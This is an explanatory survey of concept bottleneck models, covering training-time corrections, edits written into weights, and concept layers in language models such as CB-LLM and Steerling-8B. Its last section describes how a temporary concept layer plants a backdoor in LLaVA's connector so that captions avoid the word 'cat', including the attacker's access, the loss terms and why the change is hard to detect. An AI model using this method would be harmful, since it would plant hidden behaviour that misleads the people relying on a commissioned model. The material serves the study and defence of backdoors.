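One purpose of editing concepts during training is to prepare a model for corrections that people will make later. If a radiologist will correct "bone spur" when using the model, the developer can make similar corrections during training, with true values from the dataset, so that the model learns to use them well. A person still has to supply each correction during use. The other purpose is to write an edit into the weights, so that the model behaves differently even when nobody is editing it. The inserted value doesn't have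 to be true for this purpose. For example, a developer might train an encoder to give "water" a low activation even in photographs of lakes.

The two purposes need different tests. Training that prepares a model for corrections has worked if accuracy rises quickly when users correct concepts and barely falls when they don't. An edit written into the model has worked if its behaviour changes on new inputs without anyone correcting its concepts.

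### Why training schemes respond differently to corrections

Koh and colleagues found that independent models made the best use of a full set of corrections. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, also found that corrections on the bird photographs worked best after independent training. Their explanation is that the task head in sequential and joint models never trains on true concept values, so a corrected list can be unlike anything it has processed before.

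On SkinCon, a set of skin disease images that medical experts labelled with concepts, corrections made sequential and joint models worse. The joint model started with a low error, and replacing its activations with ones and zeros raised that error. Shin and colleagues suspect that the list of concepts was too short for the task and that the corrections erased extra information in the activations (leakage). Even after they corrected every concept, the error on SkinCon stayed near 29%, while on birds it fell to zero.

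The bird dataset is unusually favourable to corrections because majority voting gave each species a single set of labels, so the full list of true values almost identifies the species. Shin and colleagues point out that this can make a correct report cause a mistake. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but a few have white ones, and the majority vote labels them all black. A user who correctly reports white underparts can therefore mislead the model. Training-time interventions on this dataset insert the same majority values, so they prepare a model for corrections that describe a typical bird of the species rather than the bird in the photograph.

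Independent training amounts to correcting every concept in every training example, but independent models can be much less accurate before anyone corrects their concept estimates. *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) reports 60% accuracy on birds for independent models, against 78% for joint models that pass raw scores to the task head. Sequential models, which have the same kind of encoder but train the head on its estimates, did even worse, at 53%, so training the head on true values doesn't explain the gap. A more likely cause is that the encoder in both schemes never learns from the species label. This suggests keeping joint training but giving the task head true concept values some of the time.

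### Random corrections in concept embedding models

RandInt, short for random interventions, does this. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, designed it for concept embedding models. For each concept, the encoder of such a model computes a vector c⁺ that stands for "present" and a vector c⁻ that stands for "absent". Both depend on the image. A scoring function reads the two vectors and estimates the probability p that the concept is present. The task head then receives a mixture:

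ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

Suppose c⁺ is (3, 0), c⁻ is (0, 2) and p is 0.1. The mixture is (0.3, 1.8), which is mostly the "absent" vector, c⁻. If a user sees that the concept is present and sets p to 1, the task head receives (3, 0) instead.

RandInt makes the same replacement at random during training. For each concept in each example, it sets p to the true value with a fixed probability (one in four in the main experiments) and otherwise keeps the model's estimate. After training, the model uses its own estimates unless a user corrects them.

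The replacement changes which vector learns from the task. Training adjusts each quantity according to its gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to that quantity. If G is the gradient of the task loss at the mixture ĉ, the two vectors directly receive these shares of it:

c⁺ receives p·G, and c⁻ receives (1 − p)·G.

In the example, the concept is present but p is 0.1, so c⁻ receives 90% of the task gradient. Training mostly adjusts the "absent" vector to help classify an image that contains the concept. The "present" vector, which a user's correction would bring in, hardly changes. When RandInt sets p to 1, c⁺ receives the whole task gradient. The task gradient also stops reaching the scoring function through this concept, because p is now a fixed number. The concept loss still updates both vectors, since the scoring function uses both to make its estimate. RandInt therefore makes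 the most difference for concepts that the model estimates badly, which are also those users most need to correct.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested the method on birds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. They used eight yes-or-no attributes to define 256 classes of face, but gave the models only six of the attributes as concepts. Before any corrections, concept embedding models trained with RandInt classified 77.1% of birds and 30.6% of faces correctly. Ordinary joint models that pass probabilities to the task head scored 73.0% and 25.1%, and networks without concept supervision scored 73.4% and 26.8%.

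Those gains combine the effects of the vectors and of RandInt. To separate them, the researchers trained concept embedding models without RandInt and plotted accuracy as they corrected more concepts. Corrections improved accuracy much more in the models trained with RandInt. Replacing concepts more often during training slightly lowered accuracy before corrections, and the benefit levelled off when about one concept in four was replaced. On birds, independent models still tended to gain more from accurate corrections, but they lost accuracy faster when the corrections were wrong.

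RandInt works less well in ordinary concept bottleneck models. In these models, c⁺ is the number 1 and c⁻ is 0, so when a concept is replaced, the task head can learn from the corrected value but the task gradient has nothing to adjust in the encoder. In the 2022 experiments, RandInt helped ordinary models slightly on birds and hurt them on CelebA, where the list of concepts was incomplete. As the probability of replacement approaches one, the method becomes similar to independent training.

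### Learning which concepts to correct

RandInt treats all concepts as equally likely to need correction. It also penalises a wrong answer by the same amount whether the model has received one correction or twenty, so the model has no particular incentive to improve as it receives more help. The 2023 paper by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues addresses both problems with IntCEM, an intervention-aware concept embedding model. It includes a small network, called the intervention policy, that chooses which concept to correct next. For each training image, the procedure is:

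1. Correct a random set of concepts and predict the label.
2. Let the policy choose another concept, given the current concept vectors and the list of concepts already corrected.
3. Replace the estimate for that concept with its true value, and repeat the second step until the model has received a randomly chosen number of further corrections, T.
4. Predict the label again.

Three losses drive the training. One is the usual concept loss. The rollout loss trains the policy to imitate an oracle called Skyline, which knows the right label and always picks the concept whose correction most increases that label's probability. The prediction loss combines the errors before and after the policy's corrections:

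(E_before + γᵀ · E_after) / (1 + γᵀ),

where each E is the cross-entropy of a label prediction and γ is slightly more than 1. With γ = 1.1, the final prediction has 52% of the weight after one correction and 64% after six, so mistakes cost more when the model has had more help. The gradient of this loss also reaches the policy, which can therefore learn from the effect of its choices on the final answer as well as from the oracle.

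The researchers tested IntCEM on five tasks. In two of them, the model must decide whether the digits in 12 handwritten images add up to at least half the maximum possible total. Each incomplete task leaves out some of the concepts. The table shows performance before any corrections, measured as accuracy in per cent except on the digit tasks, which use AUROC. AUROC is the chance, also in per cent, that the model scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

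| Task | Ordinary joint model (raw scores) | Concept embedding model with RandInt | IntCEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 86.1 | 90.1 | 92.1 |
| Digits, incomplete | 84.0 | 86.6 | 89.4 |
| Birds | 78.2 | 79.0 | 78.0 |
| Birds, incomplete | 68.4 | 75.5 | 74.7 |
| CelebA | 23.9 | 31.0 | 38.1 |

IntCEM loses about one point on the bird tasks and gains on the others, but its main advantage appears after corrections. On birds and CelebA, correcting a random quarter of the concepts raised its accuracy by about 10%, and it overtook all the other models. After many corrections, IntCEM with randomly chosen concepts even outperformed a concept embedding model with concepts chosen by Skyline. A version of IntCEM trained with only random corrections did worse, so the learned policy contributed to the improvement. Each pass through the bird data took about 60% longer than for a concept embedding model.

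In the CelebA task, six true attributes narrow a face down to four of the 256 classes but don't determine which of the four is right. The vectors c⁺ and c⁻ still come from the image, though, so a corrected concept can still carry information about the two missing attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found more leakage in IntCEM than in the other models and suggest that it may be healthy in this design. A correction in IntCEM therefore selects a vector that contains other information besides whether the concept is present.

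Training a model to respond to corrections also makes it respond to bad ones. The 2022 models could withstand a few wrong corrections, but IntCEM responds more strongly to any intervention, including a malicious one. The training procedure always supplies true values, so the model never learns to discount false ones.

Adding IntCEM's losses to ordinary concept bottleneck models did not improve those that pass probabilities to the task head, and it made some of them worse. Models that pass raw scores benefited after many corrections, but their results varied widely between training runs. The paper's explanation, as for RandInt, is that overwriting an activation with a fixed number blocks the gradient to the encoder.

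### Making an ordinary network respond to edits

These methods require a model with a concept layer and a training set full of concept labels. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, start instead from an ordinary trained network and a small set of examples with concept labels. They first train a probe q to predict the concepts from the network's activations z at some layer. When a user supplies concept values c′, a search finds new activations z′ that minimise

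λ · (concept loss between q(z′) and c′) + (distance between z′ and z).

The first term makes the probe's output match what the user specified, the second keeps the activations close to their original values, and λ sets the balance between them. The later layers then compute a new answer from z′. With a linear probe and ordinary distance, the search moves the activations only in directions that the probe reads. If the later layers depend little on those directions, even a perfect edit will barely change the answer.

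Laguna and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call intervenability, the average task loss before an edit minus the average task loss after it. Suppose the animal in the earlier cat-and-dog example is a dog. Correcting "pointed ears" raised the probability of "dog" from 0.23 to 0.69, so the cross-entropy fell from 1.46 to 0.37, and the edit contributes 1.09 to the average. A negative intervenability would mean that corrections increase the loss on average.

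They then fine-tune only the layers after the edit so that the network predicts well from edited activations, leaving the earlier layers and the probe unchanged. The table compares the models' AUROC without any edits.

| Data | Original network | Fine-tuned for edits | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.713 |
| Photographs of animals | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.988 |
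| CIFAR-10 | 0.879 | 0.873 | not trained |
| Chest x-rays | 0.789 | 0.808 | 0.765 |

The differences on the artificial data are well within the variation between runs. The x-ray result is more informative. The task was to decide whether an x-ray showed any abnormal finding, and the concepts were particular findings, such as a fracture. Marking a fracture as present more or less answers the question, yet such edits did not improve the original network's predictions. After fine-tuning, edits helped more than they did in the concept bottleneck model. The predicted probabilities also became more accurate without edits, with their mean squared error (the Brier score) falling from 0.444 to 0.314.

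Extra training on labelled examples doesn't explain these gains. When the researchers used the same examples to fine-tune the x-ray network to predict the concepts as a side task, its AUROC was 0.785, slightly below the original network's. Edits to it were also less effective. A network can learn to predict concepts accurately without learning to use them for its answer, so it helps to train on the edits themselves.

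### Letting one correction inform the others

In all these models, correcting one concept leaves the estimates of the others unchanged, whereas a person who learns that a bird has white wings would also think a white belly more likely. Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ignoring such relations makes users correct more concepts than necessary. Their baseline model needed an average of 13 corrections per bird photograph to raise accuracy from about 68% to 90%. They add a small network that revises only the uncorrected concepts after each correction. In some cases this cut the number of corrections needed for a given accuracy by more than 70%. A developer can attach the network to a trained model or train it together with IntCEM, whose training already simulates a series of corrections.

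Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a statistical formula for the revision. They keep a trained concept bottleneck model fixed and add a module that learns how the concept scores vary together. Suppose the scores for "white wing" and "white belly" each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8. The model estimates them at −1 and −0.5, so it considers both concepts unlikely. If a user corrects "white wing" to 3, the expected score for "white belly" becomes

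−0.5 + 0.8 × (3 − (−1)) = 2.7,

and the model now considers a white belly likely as well.

The researchers trained the module with and without simulated corrections. Unlike RandInt, their procedure corrects a fixed number of concepts each time and averages the loss over several random choices for each example. The table shows the results on birds. The third column summarises accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the number of corrected concepts rises from none to all. The training time in the last two rows is for the added module alone.

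| Model | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy over the course of correction | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original concept bottleneck model | 67.4% | 0.9551 | 7,204 seconds |
| With the module, no simulated corrections | 68.4% | 0.9680 | 740 seconds |
| With the module and simulated corrections | 68.2% | 0.9704 | 14,084 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from modelling how concepts vary together. Simulated corrections added a further 0.0024 and made the module take 19 times as long to train. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only this dataset, but the comparison suggests that a model can become much more responsive to corrections without being trained on them.

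*Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) still uses RandInt, to train models in which a concept such as "contains vegetables" has narrower concepts beneath it, such as "contains onions". The method finds the narrower concepts automatically from recurring patterns in the vectors of an existing concept embedding model. Before corrections, the new model was about as accurate as a concept embedding model (74% against 76% on birds, and 78% against 79% on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs). Correcting the narrower concepts usually raised accuracy, although correcting some had no effect or lowered it slightly. Confirming "contains onions" sets the estimates for the other concepts under "contains vegetables" to zero, which may be a weakness because a kitchen with onions may also contain carrots. Hill and colleagues did not train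 a version without RandInt, so their results don't show how much it contributed.

### Writing an edit into the weights

All the methods so far insert true concept values and rely on a person to supply more of them later. For a change to persist without further intervention, training has to alter the weights that produce the concept activation. Overwriting the activation in an ordinary concept bottleneck model doesn't alter those weights, because the fixed number blocks the gradient. The developer can instead let the network compute the activation as usual and penalise any difference from an edited target.

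A network with one trainable weight, u, shows what happens next. It computes an internal feature h = u·x from an input x, and a concept layer with a frozen weight of 2 computes the concept activation a = 2h. At the start u = 1, and the only training example is x = 1, so a = 2. The developer wants the activation to indicate that the concept is absent, so the target is 0 and the loss is a²/2.

By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to u is a · 2x, which equals 4u when x = 1. A gradient step of size 0.1 therefore changes u to u − 0.1 × 4u, or 0.6u. The table shows two such steps. Its last two rows show the activation for a new input, x = 3, and the output of a separate head that computes 1.5h from the same feature. Neither is used in training.

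| Quantity | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight u | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Concept activation a at x = 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Concept activation a at x = 3 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.16 |
| Separate head, 1.5h, at x = 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

The activation at x = 3 falls from 6 to 2.16, although the network never trained on that input. The separate head doesn't read the concept layer and its own weight hasn't changed, but its output also falls, from 1.5 to 0.54. Both values fall because they depend on u, which the edit changed. If the concept layer were now deleted, the head would still give 0.54. An edit can affect inputs outside the training data and outputs that bypass the concept layer, if they share features with the edited concept. The backdoor of Shen and colleagues, who remove their concept layer after training, depends on this effect.

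### How far the example carries over

With only one weight, everything in the example has to shrink together, but this is no longer true with a second weight. Let h = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂, where both weights start at 1 and training proceeds as before on the single input (1, 0). The first weight falls to 0.36, but the second gets no gradient and stays at 1. The concept activation for the input (0, 1) therefore stays at 2. For the input (−1, 2), the activation rises from 2 to 3.28, although the training was supposed to lower it.

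A more general rule covers all these cases. For a small step of size η on the training input x, the activation at another input x′ changes by approximately

−η · a(x) · [∇a(x) · ∇a(x′)],

where ∇a(x) lists the slopes of the activation at x with respect to every trainable weight. The product in brackets measures how far the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way. It is positive for x = 1 and x = 3 in the first example, zero for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and negative for (1, 0) and (−1, 2). In a large network, these slopes themselves change as training proceeds, so the rule says little about the result of thousands of steps. Researchers have to measure how far an edit spreads.

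The effect of an edit also depends on which weights can change. If u is frozen and the factor 2 is trainable, the same two steps lower both the factor and the concept activation from 2 to 1.62, but h and the separate head's output stay the same. Laguna and colleagues chose a similar setup, changing only the layers after the edit, partly so that other tasks could keep using the network's internal features unchanged. A developer who wants an edit to survive the removal of the concept layer has to let the shared features change instead.

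Real training also includes an ordinary task loss, which may work against the edit. Suppose a squared-error loss of equal weight penalises the separate head for departing from its original output of 1.5 at x = 1. More training would then bring u to 0.36, where the two losses balance, rather than to zero. If the head's weight can also change, it can rise from 1.5 to about 4.17 and restore the original output for every x, because the edit shrank the feature without removing the information in it.

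## How are concept layers added to models that generate text?

The classifiers in the earlier sections make one prediction per input, while a language model makes one for every token (a word or part of a word), often choosing from more than 100,000 possible tokens. Its concept activations must therefore change over the course of a sentence. For example, the word "zero" gives little evidence that a review is positive, but after "zero complaints" a unit for positive reviews should be strongly active.

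A short list of concepts also contains too little information to generate text. Four concepts, such as world, sport, business and technology news, may be enough to sort articles into four categories, but they don't record a sentence's grammar or the words already written. If the next token depended only on these concepts, two sentences about sport with the same activations would get the same next token, even if one had reached "the goalkeeper saved the" and the other "she won in straight".

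### Labelling concepts without people

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, add concept layers to existing language models, for classifying text and for writing it. They call the result a CB-LLM. Their classification datasets contain up to 560,000 texts with no concept labels, so they produce the labels automatically:

1. They ask ChatGPT for features typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. This gives between 208 and 476 concepts per dataset.
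2. A sentence-embedding model turns every text and every concept into a vector. The dot product of the two vectors is the concept's score for that text.
3. They set a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept came from the list for a different class.
4. They train the language model and its concept layer to match the scores, then train a linear task head on the concept activations.

Scoring the largest datasets took under two hours, whereas asking the language model Llama 3 about each pair of text and concept took more than eight hours for only 1,000 texts. The table shows the percentage of texts each model classified correctly. The first column gives results for a concept bottleneck model trained on those 1,000 texts, and the last gives results for a standard network without concepts.

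| Dataset | Labels from Llama 3 | CB-LLM without step 3 | CB-LLM | Standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.7 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.3 | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| News articles | 89.7 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Encyclopaedia entries | 98.4 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

The CB-LLM matches the standard network only because of the third step. Without it, the CB-LLM did worse than the model with labels from Llama 3 on three of the four datasets. The third step uses the class label. For example, a positive review that mentions high prices gets a score of zero for "overpriced" because that concept came from the negative list. The concept labels therefore partly describe the class, as the majority-vote labels for birds did, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the units represent their concepts.

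Better evidence comes from crowdworkers, who rated how well each concept matched the texts that most activated its unit. The CB-LLM averaged 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the model with labels from Llama 3. On film reviews, the two tied at 3.47, and the texts that most activated the unit for "clever and unexpected humor" included a complaint about jokes that rely on "knees in the crotch".

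### From concepts to words

For writing, Sun and colleagues start from a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. At each position in the text, the network produces a vector called the hidden state. Two layers read it side by side. The concept layer computes the named activations a, and an unsupervised layer computes a list s of unnamed values, which supply whatever else the sentence needs. A final linear layer turns both into a logit for every token in the vocabulary:

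logits = W·a + V·s + b.

W holds one weight for each pair of concept and token. If the weight between "sport" and "match" is positive, raising the sport activation makes "match" more likely.

The difficulty is that the unsupervised layer reads the same hidden state, so it can carry the topic too. Suppose the model must choose between "match" and "market", and that the sport activation a is 10 in sports articles and 0 in business articles. An unnamed unit s is +1 for sport and −1 for business. Training might settle on

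logit of "match" − logit of "market" = 0.01a + 4s.

In a business article the difference is −4, which gives "match" a probability of 2%. If a user sets a to 100, the difference rises only to −3 and the probability to 5%. Training favours this arrangement because the loss penalises large weights on the concept units but not on the unnamed ones. If s carried no information about the topic, the model would have to use a, for example with a difference of 0.8a − 4. It would predict about as well on ordinary text, but setting a to 100 would make "match" almost certain.

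Sun and colleagues therefore use adversarial training, which trains two parts of the system toward opposing goals. A linear classifier learns to predict the concept from the unsupervised layer, while that layer learns to make the classifier's probabilities uniform, such as 25% for each of four topics. The layer is trained to minimise Σ p log p over these probabilities. This sum is 0 when one topic has a probability of 1, and −1.39 when four topics are equally likely. The researchers discard the classifier after training.

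A linear classifier can miss information that the model uses. For example, two unnamed units could have the same sign in sports articles and opposite signs in business articles, so that no weighted sum of the two separates the topics. The final layer could still favour "match" when the units are (1, 1), "goal" when they are (−1, −1), and "market" or "shares" in the other two cases.

### Steering and fluency

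To test steering, the researchers set one concept activation to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. They used each dataset's class labels as concepts, so these tests involve 2 to 14 concepts and don't show how well automatic labelling works for generation.

The table gives the success rate. "No effect" is the rate for a model that ignores the edits. The last three columns give perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the generated text is to the original Llama 3. Lower values suggest more fluent writing. "Adv." stands for adversarial training.

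| Dataset | No effect | Steered, without adv. | Steered, with adv. | Perplexity, fine-tuned Llama 3 | Perplexity, without adv. | Perplexity, with adv. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 50% | 57% | 82% | 84.7 | 59.2 | 116.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 50% | 69% | 95% | 6.6 | 12.4 | 13.0 |
| News articles | 25% | 52% | 85% | 12.5 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| Encyclopaedia entries | 7% | 21% | 76% | 41.5 | 35.1 | 37.6 |

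Adversarial training made a large difference to steering on every dataset. It hardly changed perplexity except on film reviews, where perplexity nearly doubled. Sun and colleagues consider their models as fluent as the fine-tuned one, since the perplexity of garbled text can reach about 500. But across the three language models they tested, including Llama 2 and Mistral, the CB-LLM had higher perplexity than its fine-tuned counterpart in 10 of 12 comparisons, which suggests that the concept layer modestly reduces fluency. They did not compare steering with asking for sports news in a prompt, so the results don't establish that the concept layer controls the topic better than a prompt does.

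They also trained a chatbot with four concepts. Two detect whether a request is benign or harmful, and two make the reply benign or toxic. The chatbot classified 99.96% of requests correctly, and steering its replies succeeded 91% of the time. Anyone who can edit the activations can make the replies toxic as easily as benign.

### A path around the named concepts

The unsupervised layer is a side channel, a route from input to output that bypasses the named concepts. Work on classifiers shows why this complicates editing. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that correcting a concept leaves the side channel at its predicted value, so the correction may have to outweigh uncorrected evidence. Its remedy is to switch off the whole side channel at random during training, which encourages the model to rely on concepts where they are sufficient. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability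 Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) proposes a score for how much a model depends on its side channel, based on running the model so that only the concepts can affect the answer.

A text generator can't easily do without its side channel, because it needs the unnamed values to form sentences. Adversarial training restricts the side channel but doesn't eliminate it, since it targets only information about the listed concepts. A model with four news topics as concepts can still use its unnamed units to write an insult or a false claim. Shen and colleagues use neither the unsupervised layer nor adversarial training, but their concept layer is only temporary.

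With a longer list of concepts, a model might rely less on its unnamed units. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises the CB-LLM for being specific to one task and placing its concepts only at the last layer. The largest attempt so far addresses the first criticism with a list meant to cover every kind of text.

### A model with 33,732 concepts

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with a concept layer from the beginning instead of adding one to a finished model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built it and trace the design to concept bottleneck generative models, which Ismail and colleagues introduced for images in 2024. Those models also placed an unnamed channel beside the named concepts, with a loss that pushed the two to carry different information.

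The researchers built the concept list by having a language model write short tags for 44 million passages, which produced 14 million distinct tags. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller network to label about 11 billion passages. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well names fitted each concept's typical words. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people scored 3.50. A language model rated the smaller network's labels as less relevant than the concepts derived directly from the tags, with averages of 2.94 and 3.50 out of 5.

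A label says that a concept appears somewhere in a passage but not at which token. Madsen and colleagues therefore combine the activations k₁, k₂, … at the passage's tokens into the probability that at least one token expresses the concept:

k_passage = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…

Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. The concept loss compares this number with the label, so the model can learn for itself where in the passage the concept belongs. (In practice the product covers only tokens that the training procedure has hidden, because Steerling learns by filling in hidden tokens.)

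The concept layer splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of one vector per named concept. The second, û, is the same kind of sum for about 100,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns without labels. The third, ε, is whatever is left of the hidden state h. Each part makes a separate, exactly known contribution to every logit. But the three parts always add up to h, so splitting it doesn't by itself restrict what the model can compute. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, the split could be exact and still explain almost nothing if ε contributed most to the logits.

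The researchers use several training methods to prevent this. One loss trains the unnamed concepts to account for what the named ones leave out, and another penalises correlation between the two groups. During training, they also randomly drop parts of the remainder and sometimes replace predicted concepts with their labels. They tried removing ε, but kept it because removing it harmed the model's abilities too much.

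In the instruction-following version, the named and unnamed concepts together account for 89% of the size of the contributions to the logits. People may be able to read much less than 89% of each prediction, because that figure includes the unnamed concepts. It would be the same if named concepts contributed 1 unit, unnamed concepts 7 and the remainder 1.

### What the concepts cost in capability

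Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six older open models of similar size averaged from 48.2% to 67.3%, and used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training. The gap is wider after instruction training. Steerling then averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while three of the five models in that comparison scored above 50%. These comparisons can't isolate the concept layer's effect on the scores, because the models also differ in their data, computation and training methods.

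Madsen and colleagues ran a more direct test by training small models with and without the concept layer. They conclude that the layer adds a small penalty that stays the same as models grow. The evidence is tentative because the concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling. They acknowledge that this difference probably makes the fitted improvement with scale look too steep.

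### Steering the larger model

Steerling at first responded poorly to steering, even though it had a concept layer throughout training. Madsen and colleagues steered it by adding a concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers before the split, so the edit could also affect the unnamed parts. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the edit. The researchers think this is because the model had never encountered such edits in training, which fits the earlier finding that an ordinary network responds better to edits after training on them.

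Training then continued for another 150 billion tokens, including four short phases that added concept vectors. One loss rewarded activation of the matching concept unit, and another rewarded words typical of the concept. The table shows scores that a language model gave on a scale from 0 to 2, averaged over 72 random concepts. The harmonic mean is low if either score is low.

| Model | Method | Concept present | Quality of text | Harmonic mean |
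|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before further training | Concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Before further training | Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training | Steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The steering phases produced only part of the improvement. In a shorter experiment that isolated their effect, they raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19 and barely changed benchmark scores. Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced worse text, and its overall score only matched prompting's score from before the further training.

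Steering has also been uneven in models that describe images. *CFM* (2026) presents a vision model whose concept activations people can edit to change the caption a language model writes. Steering it this way beat a baseline by 5 percentage points on average, but success varied greatly between categories.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents concept steering as a replacement for thousands of safety training examples. An independent test on a medical task was much less encouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked Steerling to identify patients who needed urgent care. It recognised 47 of 132 urgent cases written by a physician. The researchers then edited the 20 concepts most associated with each type of emergency. Their best result with fixed activation values came from setting these concepts to zero. This corrected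 17 of the 85 misses but made the model miss 25 cases it had previously recognised, reducing the total recognised to 39. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 misses and introduced 29 new ones. The difference between the targeted and random edits was not statistically significant.

The test is limited evidence about concept layers in general. Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, but only about 8% of Steerling's general-purpose list falls under medicine. They also replaced concept activations directly, whereas the steering phases had trained the model to respond to vectors added in earlier layers. They sampled the original answers at random, so some would probably have changed on a second run without any edit.

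## How has a temporary concept layer been used to plant a backdoor?

Steerling kept its concept layer after training, so anyone who ran the model could see and edit its concepts. Shen and colleagues' caption backdoor, the CBL-Guided Unseen Backdoor (CGUB), uses a concept bottleneck layer (CBL) that exists only during training. CGUB aims to stop a model from using one chosen word. In the main experiment that word is "cat", so the model should describe a cat as a dog or some other animal.

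### What the attacker controls

The attacker in CGUB has access to both the training data and the training pipeline, as a contractor would if a company paid for a customised model. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes two weaker kinds of attacker. One can only add or alter training examples. The other adds malicious code to a training library to change how it computes the loss, but never sees the data or the finished model. CGUB requires more access than either has, because the attacker must train an extra layer, read its weights, and then train the model again with a different loss.

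Someone with that much control could write "dog" under pictures of cats, so Shen and colleagues exclude every caption containing the target word from the attack data. The remaining captions all come unchanged from the dataset. The attack changes the loss and not the examples, so a person searching this data for false labels would find none added by the attacker.

### How the edit enters the model

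Most of the experiments use LLaVA, which has three parts. An image encoder turns a photograph into a set of features. A small network called the connector converts those features into a form that the language model accepts, and the language model writes the caption. Shen and colleagues train only the connector and the temporary concept layer. They freeze the image encoder and the language model, including its original output head, which turns each hidden state into a probability for every word.

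The researchers first train the concept layer, a simplified version of the CB-LLM's, alongside the original head. The 100 concepts are visual attributes such as "pointed ears", "soft fur" and "whisker length", which a language model suggested for objects in the captions. At each position in a caption, the layer computes an activation for each concept, and another set of weights turns these activations into a score for every word. The model now has two output heads that take the same hidden state as input. The concept head's weights show which attributes most raise the score for "cat", and the researchers choose up to 20 of these to suppress.

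They then remove every example whose caption contains "cat", freeze the concept layer, and train the connector on the remaining examples with a three-term loss.

The first term matches the activations to an edited copy in which the chosen concepts are zero. The copy is otherwise identical, so the term is proportional to

Σ aⱼ², summed over the chosen concepts j.

Suppose a photograph of a dog produces activations of 3 for "soft fur", 1 for "pointed ears" and 2 for "green color", and the first two concepts are on the list. The squared differences are 9, 1 and 0, so training lowers the activations for fur and ears but not the one for green. This works without a picture of a cat, because dogs have fur and ears too.

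The second term keeps the two heads in agreement using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), where p is the original head's probability for a word and q is the concept head's. The table gives made-up values for one position in a dog photograph's caption, after the first term has begun to lower the concept head's score for "cat".

| Word | Original head, p | Concept head, q | p·log(p/q) |
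|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.09 |
| cat | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| animal | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.06 |

The divergence is 0.31, and it is positive only because of "cat", a word that isn't in the caption. This helps explain how the attack can affect a word that never appears in the data. The agreement term compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so it can pass the concept head's low score for "cat" to the original head whenever "cat" is a plausible alternative. Both heads are frozen and share a hidden state, so training can make them agree only by changing that state through the connector.

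The third term trains the concept head to keep predicting the correct captions. Without it, the connector could satisfy the other two terms by sending signals that switch off the chosen concepts and make both heads predict the same nonsense. Something like this did happen when Shen and colleagues left the term out. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches those that people wrote for the same photograph. On Flickr8k, a collection of captioned photographs, the clean LLaVA model has a CIDEr score of 104.8, compared with 0.1 for the model trained without the third term.

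The model's switch from "cat" to "dog" probably comes from the captions that are left, since nothing in the loss specifies it. Training on these captions still rewards the model for writing "dog" under a picture of a dog, which repairs that word when suppressing the concepts disturbs it. None of the captions contain "cat", so training doesn't repair that word. If this explanation is right, leaving out the cats helps the attack as well as restricting the attacker, because captions with the word "cat" would have worked against the edit.

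### What remains after the concept layer is removed

The delivered model has its usual architecture, and only the connector's weights have changed. The training procedure leaves the original head's weights alone, so that head must be responding to different inputs, although Shen and colleagues write that it has internalised the edit. The same effect appeared in the earlier one-weight example, where editing a concept also changed the output of a separate head that used the same feature.

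The backdoor therefore lies entirely in the connector. A question about cats with no picture attached would bypass the connector and get the same answer as before. A defender with a trusted copy of the connector could see that the weights had changed, but legitimate training on new photographs would change them too.

### Results for "cat"

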